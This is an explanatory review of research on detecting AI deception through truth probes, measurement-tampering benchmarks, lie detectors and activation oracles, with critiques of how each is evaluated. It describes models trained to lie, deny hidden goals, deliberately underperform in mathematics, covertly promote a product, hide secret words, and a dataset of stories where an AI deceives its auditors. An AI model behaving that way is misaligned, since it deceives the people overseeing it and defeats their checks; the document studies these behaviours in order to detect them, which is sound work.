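A probe on contrast pairs takes two activations for each question, one with each possible answer appended. The figures are averages over models and datasets. In two datasets the models barely learned Bob's errors, which left almost no gap to recover and produced meaningless ratios as low as −19. Anyone who uses this measure should therefore also look at the floor and ceiling.

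This is mainly evidence of translation, because the probes had never seen a Bob prompt, yet they usually reported the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. Probes trained on Bob's wrong labels on Bob prompts also failed to follow the model's output when tested on Alice prompts, which supports the idea that the models represent the truth independently of the name. A probe fitted to the correct answers on hard Bob prompts reached 0.862, against 0.867 on Alice prompts, so the information was present, and where a transferred probe fell short, the likely cause is a weak probe.

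Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, probes on later layers sometimes followed the output, and probes on early layers gave little signal of any kind. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as it does at the best layer. For Mistral 7B, average recovery also fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts mixed templates, but returned to 61% when every template ended in the same standard question.

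The fine-tuning planted errors that followed simple rules, but it also rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question. A model whose training never rewards the truth may retain less of it. The Alice and Bob design also doesn't rule out a probe that computes an easy label, such as whether a review is positive, from words encoded in the activation. An untrained network is a better check for that. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiments on recurrent networks, an older alternative to the transformer.

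Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging Bob's answers as anomalies, using only Alice's easy questions as the reference, and reached an average AUROC of up to 0.95. But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose later tested many more detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) and found that some worked well on some tasks but none worked across all models and tasks.

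### Heads that predict the sensor instead of the event

Quirky models come with correct labels for the probe, but in the vault, people have only sensor readings once the plans become too complicated. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets with this structure. Each has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where someone may have tampered with them. When every measurement is positive, the case is a "real positive" if the desired outcome happened and a "fake positive" if it did not. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that can tell real positives from fake ones, without any true labels from the untrusted part.

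The first dataset is the vault scenario in Python. A list called the vault starts with a diamond object in it. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three print statements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock remains and the protector has overwritten the other two checks. The second dataset contains stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors instead of meeting its profit target. The third concerns edits to a text, where the wrong edit can produce the expected signs. The fourth is about whether a program that passes all its listed tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

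The simple baselines fine-tune the model with a new readout head, either on the trusted cases alone or on the measurements from all cases. Roger and colleagues also froze the measurement-predicting model and fitted a new probe on the trusted cases. Their more elaborate methods give the training a reason to separate truth from measurement:

- One probe learns to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, on the theory that failed tampering looks like successful tampering.
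- Another learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- A third method deletes the direction in the activations that predicts the combined measurement, then trains a probe on the trusted cases using what remains.
- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves out part of the untrusted data when training the head that predicts the combined measurement, so that the head has less reason to use evidence of tampering.

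The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. On the Python vault, four methods clearly beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. Their summary says the four methods come close to a probe trained on the true labels, but their discussion of this dataset says they fall well short. On the stories, the probe for disagreeing measurements did best but was still far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The same probe also beat the baselines on the text edits. On the programs, no method improved much on the baselines.

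The stories show the effect of a confounded label most clearly. A probe trained on the true labels was nearly perfect, so the model's activations contained the answer. Probes trained on the trusted cases scored significantly below 0.5. If they had only learned to predict the measurements, they should have scored about 0.5, because the measurements are positive in both real and fake cases. They must have picked up some feature that goes with success in the trusted stories and with deception in the others. On the programs, the models predicted both the measurements and the true labels poorly, so the low scores there don't show that a head learned the wrong thing. Before attributing a low score to the reporter, a tester should check how well the same kind of probe does when trained on the true labels.

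### Truth probes that follow the expected answer

Monitoring a deployed model for lies raises the same problem as the Alice prompts. Developers have plenty of examples of a model answering truthfully, and fit a probe to those. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined what such a probe learns, using a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell it to an ally and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same label. With a rival, they are always opposite. For any probe fitted on allies and tested on rivals,

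$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the expected answer, because its training labels confounded the two. A probe fitted on allies and rivals together recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score is not a sign that the model had learned to hide what it knew. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. As with the quirky models, the ally-fitted probes read the truth correctly at earlier layers.

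A perfect score here doesn't prove translation either, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a copy of the text. Jayabahu tested this with a bit that the model had to infer by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe scored at chance through layer 16 and perfectly only in later layers, which copying does not easily explain. However, that model lied in only some of its rival trials, and no reward-trained model learned the lying game with an inferred bit.

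Fitting a new probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave one Llama model several differently worded instructions to deceive. For one wording, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on the rival trials, while a probe carried over from another wording scored 0.986. Both were perfect on new ally trials. The difference on the rival trials came from the probes, not the model. Jayabahu reports that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' AUROC to the pair of prompts used to fit them. A tester who compares models or prompts should keep one probe fixed and report its scores alongside those of refitted probes.

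### Wording, format and persona

Several studies find probes whose answers reverse when the form of the statements changes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on plain factual statements misclassify almost every negated statement at layers 4 to 10, but recover in the middle layers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, score between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, which pairs passages with questions and answers. A new probe fitted on HaluEval scores 0.99, and the two directions are almost perpendicular. The probes are weak, but the models do represent something that separates right from wrong answers in each dataset. One dataset isn't enough to identify a direction that works for both.

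Probes generalize better when trained on more varied data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets together raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 23 to 42 percentage points in the instruction-tuned models with reported figures, but by at most about 5 points in the older GPT-2 models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes transfer well among five types of truth. Probes fitted on sycophantic answers do not transfer to these five types, and probes fitted on a setting where the model is expected to lie score about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the types still works on all of them.

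A probe that transfers well between topics may still not be reading the model's knowledge. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography that perfectly separates lies from honest answers about science and history, and vice versa, but warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure that all three sets share. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a more demanding test. It rewords statements, keeping their meaning, until they no longer resemble pre-training text, and measures how quickly truth probes degrade. According to its subtitle, truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

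The most systematic search for confounded labels is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes they tested could tell the true answers from the false ones. But the true answers all followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. They therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]".

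| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
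| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the instructions require the wrong answer, which separates following instructions from telling the truth, so its perfect score on compliance is unsurprising. The improvement on the characters is more informative because its training data included no characters. Some confounds probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the special tests but scored 0.171 with the same character prompt.

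Here "truth" means what the model says as a default assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's belief gets the question wrong, but it may be reading something the model represents. A similar ambiguity affects *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI misalignment in human terms. *Position* applies existing deception probes to sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only", rehearsed lines and translations of deceptive sentences, and finds that the probes often raise false alarms. These results count against using the probes to detect an intention to deceive, but much less against using them to detect false sentences. A tester therefore has to decide what the reporter should report before choosing the hard cases.

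### Models trained to lie

When a model is prompted to lie, the prompt contains traces of the lie. A model trained to conceal something is a harder test, but researchers must then establish that it is lying, because a model fine-tuned to deny a goal may have learned only the denial. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Low probe scores on those models may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

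Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer, and checked the reasoning for the hidden belief. In one, the hidden belief is that the user is a woman. The model uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but answers that it has no information about her gender when she asks. The lie detectors they tested had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 (0.5 is chance) on ordinary prompted lies by the corresponding base models. On the models trained to lie, an earlier deception probe and a classifier based on output probabilities fell to about chance, and a new probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the experimenters had selected lies that show up in the reasoning. They also corrected an error in the threshold of a well-known 2025 probe,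 which lowered its detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results suggest that the probes were weak, but give no sign that they were simulating an answer.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with some of the same models. They collected 163,016 transcripts in which the last answer either does or does not contradict something earlier in the text, and trained larger probes that combine several layers and many positions. The labels required no knowledge of the model's beliefs. They tested the probes on lies that cannot be detected from the transcript alone. Eight of the test models had hidden goals, and seven of those came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC for telling these models' false denials from honest ones was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.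 For Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest.

In a comparison close to the identical-text test, two models deny the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe could not have learned from its training transcripts which model was lying, but a constant difference between the two fine-tuned models could have shifted its scores. This result and the transfer from visible contradictions to hidden goals are together the best evidence so far that a truth probe can read a model's own belief.

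The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the written reasoning. Their probes performed about as well as asking the model whether it had been truthful. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

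The model with a score of 0.63 deliberately underperforms in mathematics and denies it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when it makes the denial, and the score did rise to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They explain another miss in a similar way. One model secretly promotes a cloud provider to business customers, and the probe caught 94% of its denials to them but only 2% of its denials to free users, with whom the model behaves normally. Both explanations are plausible, but such explanations could excuse any miss. Testers need to use independent evidence to decide what the model believes in each context before they look at the probe's scores.

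## Explainers that answer from their own stored knowledge

Unlike a probe, an explainer starts as a complete language model that already contains facts such as which sport LeBron James plays. It can therefore answer many questions about an activation once it has roughly inferred the text behind it. In *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, listed in the ICML 2026 program, Li and colleagues studied how much explainers depend on such knowledge. They examined Patchscopes and LatentQA training, the two methods most later explainers build on.

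### How Patchscopes and LatentQA training work

Suppose an experimenter uses Patchscopes to find out what a subject model represents on reading "players such as LeBron James":

1. Run the subject on the text and save one activation, $h_i^{\ell}$, from layer $\ell$ and position $i$.
2. Write a prompt for the explainer that contains a placeholder, such as "The professional sport played by x".
3. Run the explainer on this prompt as far as layer $\ell^*$, then overwrite its activation at the placeholder with $h_i^{\ell}$.
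4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the text that the explainer generates.

The explainer is often a copy of the subject, which gives it some chance of interpreting the pasted vector. But activations from a middle layer differ from those an early layer normally receives, and the results are often erratic.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the explainer to cope with this mismatch. LatentQA is their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) is the training method. They had one of OpenAI's models write short dialogues, each with an instruction ("Imagine you are a pirate"), a user message ("What color is the sky?") and a reply in character. The same model wrote questions and answers about each dialogue, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues ran the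 subject on the dialogue, took its activations at layer 15 and pasted them into layer 0 of a copy. They then fine-tuned the copy to maximize

$$\sum \log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid h^{15}_1, \dots, h^{15}_n, \text{question})$$

over 16,732 training examples.

The explainer could answer by reading the words of the instruction out of the activations at those words. For part of the data, it therefore received only activations from the user's message or the reply, which still carry traces of the instruction. This makes text inversion harder but does not prevent it. The training answers also describe what the instruction asked for, and nobody measured whether the subject model represented it, so the loss does not favour reading the subject model's own plan over inferring it from the instruction.

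### Facts that any reader of the text could supply

Pan and colleagues tested LIT on questions about well-known facts and found it 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes and 38.2 points more accurate than earlier explainers. Li and colleagues used six tasks of this kind: identifying a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product and a star's constellation. The text mentions the athlete or food, but the answer requires outside knowledge.

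When Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 the text itself and no activations, it averaged 0.64 across the six tasks. LIT also averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes 0.38. (Patchscopes rose to 0.49 when they ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel, so small differences between its scores mean little.)

This result is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against LIT, because even a perfect translator would have tied with a text-only model that knew the same facts as the subject.

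In their inversion test, they checked whether the text recoverable from the activations was enough to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the subject's input from its layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to a language model that saw nothing else. With activations from every position, the reconstructions were almost word for word. For a second subject, Ministral, answers from reconstructed text averaged 0.68 over the six tasks, compared with 0.61 for LIT.

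Text reconstructed from a single activation was much rougher. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the topic but loses the name. Answers from such reconstructions still beat Patchscopes on every task when Patchscopes was limited to one fixed pair of layers. The inversion test shows that an explainer could perform this well using only text inversion and stored knowledge. Whether LIT works that way is unknown, because nobody has checked whether it reconstructs the text internally.

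The question's wording also affected the answer. Li and colleagues took activations from a text about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin and asked LIT for the official currency. When the question added that the currency "must be" the shekel, LIT answered that it was. When the question suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT answered with the New Zealand dollar instead. The activations were the same both times, so the false answer came from the prompt.

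### Invented people

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to separate the explainer's knowledge from the subject's. It is a set of 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the subject on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. At test time, the subject's only input was "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the explainer had to use the resulting activations to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x".

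PersonaQA has three versions. In the basic version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version randomly reassigns the same attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, all the names and attributes are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Subject learned | Answers scored against | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
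|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | Text only | 36% | 13% | 0% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| Basic | Basic | Patchscopes | 17% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Basic | Basic | LIT | 72% | 19% | 1% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Text only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | LIT | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
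| Shuffled | Basic | LIT | 94% | 17% | 3% | 49% | 36% | 42% |

These are the figures for Llama 3. On the fantasy version, all three methods scored zero on every attribute.

In the last row of the table, the subject had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz is French, yet LIT named the country that the person's name suggests for 94% of the people. With the subject that had learned the countries that the names suggest, LIT named them for only 72%. The biographies can therefore have contributed little to the 72%.

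Li and colleagues conclude that the explainer was using its own associations with the names. That is likely, but the subject is also a Llama model, and fine-tuning on biographies may not have erased what it learned earlier about names like Mohammad. Its activations may well represent "probably Pakistani" alongside "French", or instead of it when the text is only "My name is Mohammad Aziz". An explainer that reported this association would be describing something in the subject's activations, although not the fact that the experimenters planted.

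The fantasy names avoid this problem because neither model has any associations with them. The subject had learned the facts, since it completed phrases such as "x is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But it may retrieve a country only when the text calls for one, and "My name is x" does not. The explainer would also have to spell out a word it had never seen. So the zeros are evidence that the explainers failed to report what the subject knew, but not of whether the activations contained it or what the explainers did instead.

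### Repeated attempts and a weak probe

Patchscopes seems to do better than LIT on the shuffled sports and board games, at 24% and 27%. Its scoring rule explains most of this. For each activation from the subject, Li and colleagues pasted it into each of the explainer's 32 layers in turn and counted the answer as right if any of the 32 outputs contained it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

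$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

Over 32 attempts, a success rate of 0.85% per attempt is enough to produce 24%. To check this, Li and colleagues prompted a text-only model 32 times, without giving it any activations, and applied the same rule. It scored 19% on each of sports and board games.

Their next experiment used a larger fantasy population of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the subject on facts about all 200 people and the explainer on facts about 160 of them. On the other 40, LIT now averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement over zero to the overlap between the two models' knowledge, and suggest that an explainer may need to share its subject's knowledge.

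This inference is weaker than the others. The explainer had learned the vocabulary but had never read about the 40 test people, and because their attributes were arbitrary, it could not work them out from the other 160. With ten equally common values, guessing would be right 10% of the time, or about 24 times in 240 answers (40 people with six attributes each). LIT's average corresponds to about 58. If guessing doesn't explain the excess, it came from the subject, and the experiment is evidence of translation. But some values may have been much more common than others. An explainer that always named a value shared by a quarter of the people would score 25% without reading anything, so the figures can't be interpreted without knowing how common the most frequent values were.

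To test whether the activations contained the facts, Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each attribute on the 160 people and tested it on the 40. The probes averaged 25%, ranging from 18% to 38%. They were weak, fitted in five iterations to activations of 4,096 numbers each, so better probes might find more. They could also have exploited common values, as LIT could. With 10% as the floor, the probes gained 15 points and LIT gained 14. That would mean LIT extracted nearly everything that was linearly available at layer 15, and that most of its errors came from missing information rather than simulation. For countries, part of the limit was the subject model, which recalled only 20% of them itself.

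The choice of layers may also have lowered the scores. Li and colleagues averaged over the subject's first 15 layers, whereas *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found that explainers of another model generally did best with activations from that model's middle and late layers. But averaging cannot explain the zeros, because an average of zero means the explainer failed at all 15 layers.

### An explainer that knows more than its subject

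Li and colleagues then ran a test in which only the explainer had learned about the fantasy people, and the subject was an ordinary Llama 3. LIT named the right attribute 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 37%.

| | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer's own recall before LIT training | 14% | 93% | 73% | 66% | 97% | 69% |
| LIT on the ignorant subject | 12% | 45% | 28% | 23% | 26% | 28% |
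| Patchscopes on the ignorant subject | 24% | 38% | 34% | 42% | 35% | 50% |

This is the clearest case of simulation in the study, because the subject had no beliefs about these people to translate. Every correct answer, including lucky guesses, came from the explainer, so the conclusion holds whatever the level of chance.

The chance rate matters only for the further claim that the explainer recognized the people. LIT scored 12% on countries, about what guessing among ten values would give, and 45% on foods, well above chance. These scores are consistent with the explainer itself recalling few countries and nearly all the foods. The Patchscopes scores are not evidence of recognition, because 32 independent guesses among ten values would include the right one 97% of the time.

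When LIT did recognize someone, the question contained only the placeholder, so LIT must have recovered the name from the activations and then recalled the rest from its own stored knowledge. An explainer that works this way would pass a swap test but fail a test that runs identical text through two subject models that hold different facts.

LIT training does not teach an explainer to answer that the subject doesn't know, so the experiment shows only that an explainer fills gaps in the subject's knowledge, not that it overrides facts the subject represents. The subject's own associations may explain the 94% figure for shuffled countries, which otherwise looks like overriding. A test that combined the strengths of both experiments would teach the explainer and the subject different attributes for the same fantasy people, then count how often the explainer gave each model's version.

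In one appendix experiment, the explainer did use information from the subject. Li and colleagues gave a subject trained on the shuffled data a list of one person's attributes, ending in "Their name is". The explainer had learned the unshuffled data, so it could not have matched those attributes to the right person on its own. With activations from the last layers, it still produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, though never a full name. It produced none when the subject had also learned the unshuffled data. Li and colleagues discount this result because the explainer is a near-copy of the subject, so pasting a late activation into the same layer just finishes the subject's computation. The explainer is then unnecessary, since one could read the subject's next word directly. But the name did come from the subject, so this is still a small case of translation.

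### Planted facts that later explainers recovered

The main reply to these results is *Activation Oracles*, which reports that explainers with broader training can recover biographical facts absent from the prompt. The original PersonaQA data were not public, so the experimenters built their own version for the test with guidance from Li and colleagues. Their version used only the shuffled design, with 100 people and 50,000 training texts. As before, the subject read only "My name is" and the name, and the explainer had learned nothing about these people.

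The subject models were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for one trained on the full data mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, and adding more kinds of training data made no measurable difference.

Several things differed from the earlier study besides the subjects. The oracles trained on about a million examples of several kinds, including the LatentQA data, and on activations from three depths of the subject instead of one. For the open models, the experimenters also added a rescaled activation to the explainer's own, where LIT overwrites it. With so many changes at once, a comparison with the earlier scores can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. (The Claude oracles differed again: they overwrote activations and used a single middle layer.)

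A score of 14% needs the same scrutiny as LIT's 24%. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing one of these would be right 3% to 5% of the time, though attributes with a few popular values are easier to guess. A trained explainer also answers more directly than an untrained one and may have learned to name popular foods and sports, which would raise its score even if it read nothing from the activations. The shuffling is evidence in the oracles' favour, because it reassigned every person's original attributes, so an explainer that guessed from the name would usually be wrong. The most direct control would be to give the oracle activations from the subject before it was trained on the biographies. If accuracy fell back to 5%, the difference would have come from what the subject had learned.

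The experimenters could not fit a probe because each value had too few examples, so the best possible score is unknown. The subject models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the subject models on the yes-or-no questions, possibly because the activations held facts that the subject models could not use in that format.

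The 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 is hard to explain by guessing. Taken together, the results make it likely that an explainer can sometimes report facts that are neither in the prompt nor in its own memory, so Li and colleagues' zeros are not a limit on the whole approach. But the oracles were wrong in 65% to 86% of cases, and *Activation Oracles* notes that they often give an answer even when their confidence is low, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. A user who gets a plausible country for an unfamiliar person has no easy way to tell a reading from a guess. (The PersonaQA score in Bauer and colleagues' benchmark can't settle the matter, because they describe that task as questions about the subject's instructions.)

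The AI company Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the oracles, concedes that an explainer may be too capable for its job. In its example, a subject has registered several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds might make that inference itself and report it, though the subject never did. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes this problem to the question-and-answer format, in which the explainer reads the activation and works out an answer in a single step.

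Except in experiments with invented people, the explainer and its subject usually share most of their knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an attempt to use an oracle on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a fine-tuned version of Qwen, a Chinese model that had already learned the censored facts. It answered more readily without activations than with them. Oracle training may have weakened Qwen's tendency to withhold those facts. If so, a correct answer would reveal only the oracle's own knowledge, not that of the model under study.

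## Activation oracles that work from nearby text

Activation oracles are trained mostly to guess words near the activations they receive. This makes them good at text inversion, or recovering text from activations, which is enough to answer many of the questions people ask them. Oracles have also recovered secrets that appear nowhere in the text, but mostly from models fine-tuned to hide something. They have added much less on ordinary models.

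### Training on nearby words

The training set in *Activation Oracles* has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives 1 to 50 consecutive activations from a web page or chat and must produce the words just before or after them. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and 64,000 are LatentQA questions about the subject's instructions.

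The oracle starts as a copy of the subject. After the copy's second layer, each activation $v_i$ from the subject is added to the copy's own activation $h_i$ at a placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, and even the difference between two models' activations.

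The developers tried to limit text inversion by giving the oracle only a single activation for two thirds of the yes-or-no questions. Many of the questions can be solved by text inversion when the oracle has the whole sequence.

Training on nearby words also helps with questions that can't be answered from those words. On Qwen3-8B, adding this training produced large gains in recovering secret words and invented biographies, neither of which appeared in the input. Bauer and colleagues still consider web text a poor choice for this training, since predicting how a web page continues requires the earlier text but little information about what the subject model is thinking.

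### Audits of models with a secret

*Activation Oracles* reports four audits of fine-tuned subjects. In the first, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give clues to a secret word without stating it. The auditor demanded the word, the subject deflected, and the oracle had to name it from the subject's activations. In the second, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction encoded in its prompt. In the third, the subject had learned to assume a user's gender and to deny knowing it.

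The fourth audit used six models fine-tuned on bad financial, medical or sporting advice mixed with ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning was about.

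| Audit | Oracle | Best rival that reads internals | Compared with methods that only prompt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | Equal or better |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% | Worse |
| User's gender | 97% | Lower | Equal or better |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | Slightly better |

In the last audit, a score of 2 out of 5 means the agent roughly identified the topic. There was little more to find, because only one of the six models gave misaligned answers at a notable rate (18%). The encoded instruction is the weakest evidence of translation, since an oracle could in principle recover the code from the activations and decode it itself. The secret word and the gender are stronger evidence because they were not in the prompt at all.

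A subject's deflections might still contain clues to its word. Bersia and Gaintseva removed most of these clues by having subjects write controlled, uninformative text while the oracle read their activations. Their subjects were versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen still did well on this text when the subjects had learned to play the game cooperatively. For cooperative subjects fine-tuned only on the game, it named the exact word 94% of the time, averaged over all the prompts tested. It did worse on subjects trained to refuse.

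This is good evidence that an oracle can report something that isn't in the text. The oracle may be reading a constant mark left by fine-tuning rather than a word the subject is using at that moment, but that is enough for an auditor looking for the secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on a particular subject's activations recovered that subject's word exactly only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on subjects with other words. They had expected training on the subject to help. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, which shows that an oracle can represent a fact it receives without reporting it. Undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's middle layers partly restored the answer. One plausible reason for the failure is that a word present in every training activation never helps to distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle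 learns to ignore it.

### Tests on ordinary Qwen 3 models

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post from March 2026, applies the released oracles to Qwen 3 models that have no planted secret. A grading model rated 49.4% of a sample of answers as vague or generic, such as that the Qwen model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the Qwen model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

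Three of the tests were designed so that text inversion would not help. In the first, Qwen received arithmetic problems with its written reasoning turned off, and the oracle had to predict the number Qwen was about to produce. The correct answers to four of the problems were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. The oracle answered "the number 10" to all four when asked one way, and mostly 12 when asked another way. It also gave these numbers for 1 + 1.

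These answers are confabulations, since they don't depend on the problem. It is less clear that the oracle missed information it could have read from the activations. Before the first digit, the activations may not contain a number as awkward as −8369, and nobody fitted a probe to find out. That explanation is less convincing for 1 + 1. The experimenters also point out that the right number might have ranked high among the answers the oracle did not give, but they did not check this.

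For the second test, an identical-text test, the experimenters wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen's solutions to the complete problems and inserted them into its solutions to the incomplete ones. Each time, they asked the oracle whether information was missing.

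The oracle answered yes for 59% of the phrases when nothing was missing and for 57% when a fact was missing. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never named the missing fact, though the post's summary says it did once. When Qwen continued an incomplete problem in its own words, the rate of yes answers rose to 78%, but the text was also different in that case.

This is the clearest sign that the oracle's verdicts followed the tokens. It doesn't prove that the oracle ignored a readable fact, because Qwen's activations may not have encoded that anything was missing, at least not at those positions. Bauer and colleagues, who reused the task, say it may be an impossible one for an oracle. A yes-or-no verdict can also stay the same while the probabilities behind it change.

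The third test concerned sycophancy, here meaning that the subject changes its answer to suit the user. The experimenters used moral dilemmas where a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer, although its written reasoning never mentioned the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle separated 10 hinted from 10 unhinted responses with an AUROC of 0.60. (The post's summary gives 0.55, but in the body that is the score for predicting which answer Qwen was about to choose.) A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the experimenters scored it on its own training data, so it may have memorized the examples.

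With 20 responses, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.60 is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with chance and with the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues later measured for the original oracle on a task built from the same collection of dilemmas. They attribute the earlier poor result to the oracle's tendency to answer "no". But the forum post also used AUROC, which largely avoids that problem, so the small sample is a better explanation.

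### Why the model changes course

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and recheck a result. The experimenters collected 2,300 such turns and asked the oracle what Qwen was uncertain about, giving it activations from only a few tokens. About 230 answers (10%) were correct and specific. They then removed the cases that a language model could also answer from the preceding text, which left about 100, or just under 5%. In a separate comparison, a language model got 0 of 181 answers right when it saw only the same few tokens, and 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt.

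The oracle may have produced the remaining 100 answers by translating the subject's state, though some may be lucky guesses. The filter may also have removed answers that the oracle did read from that state.

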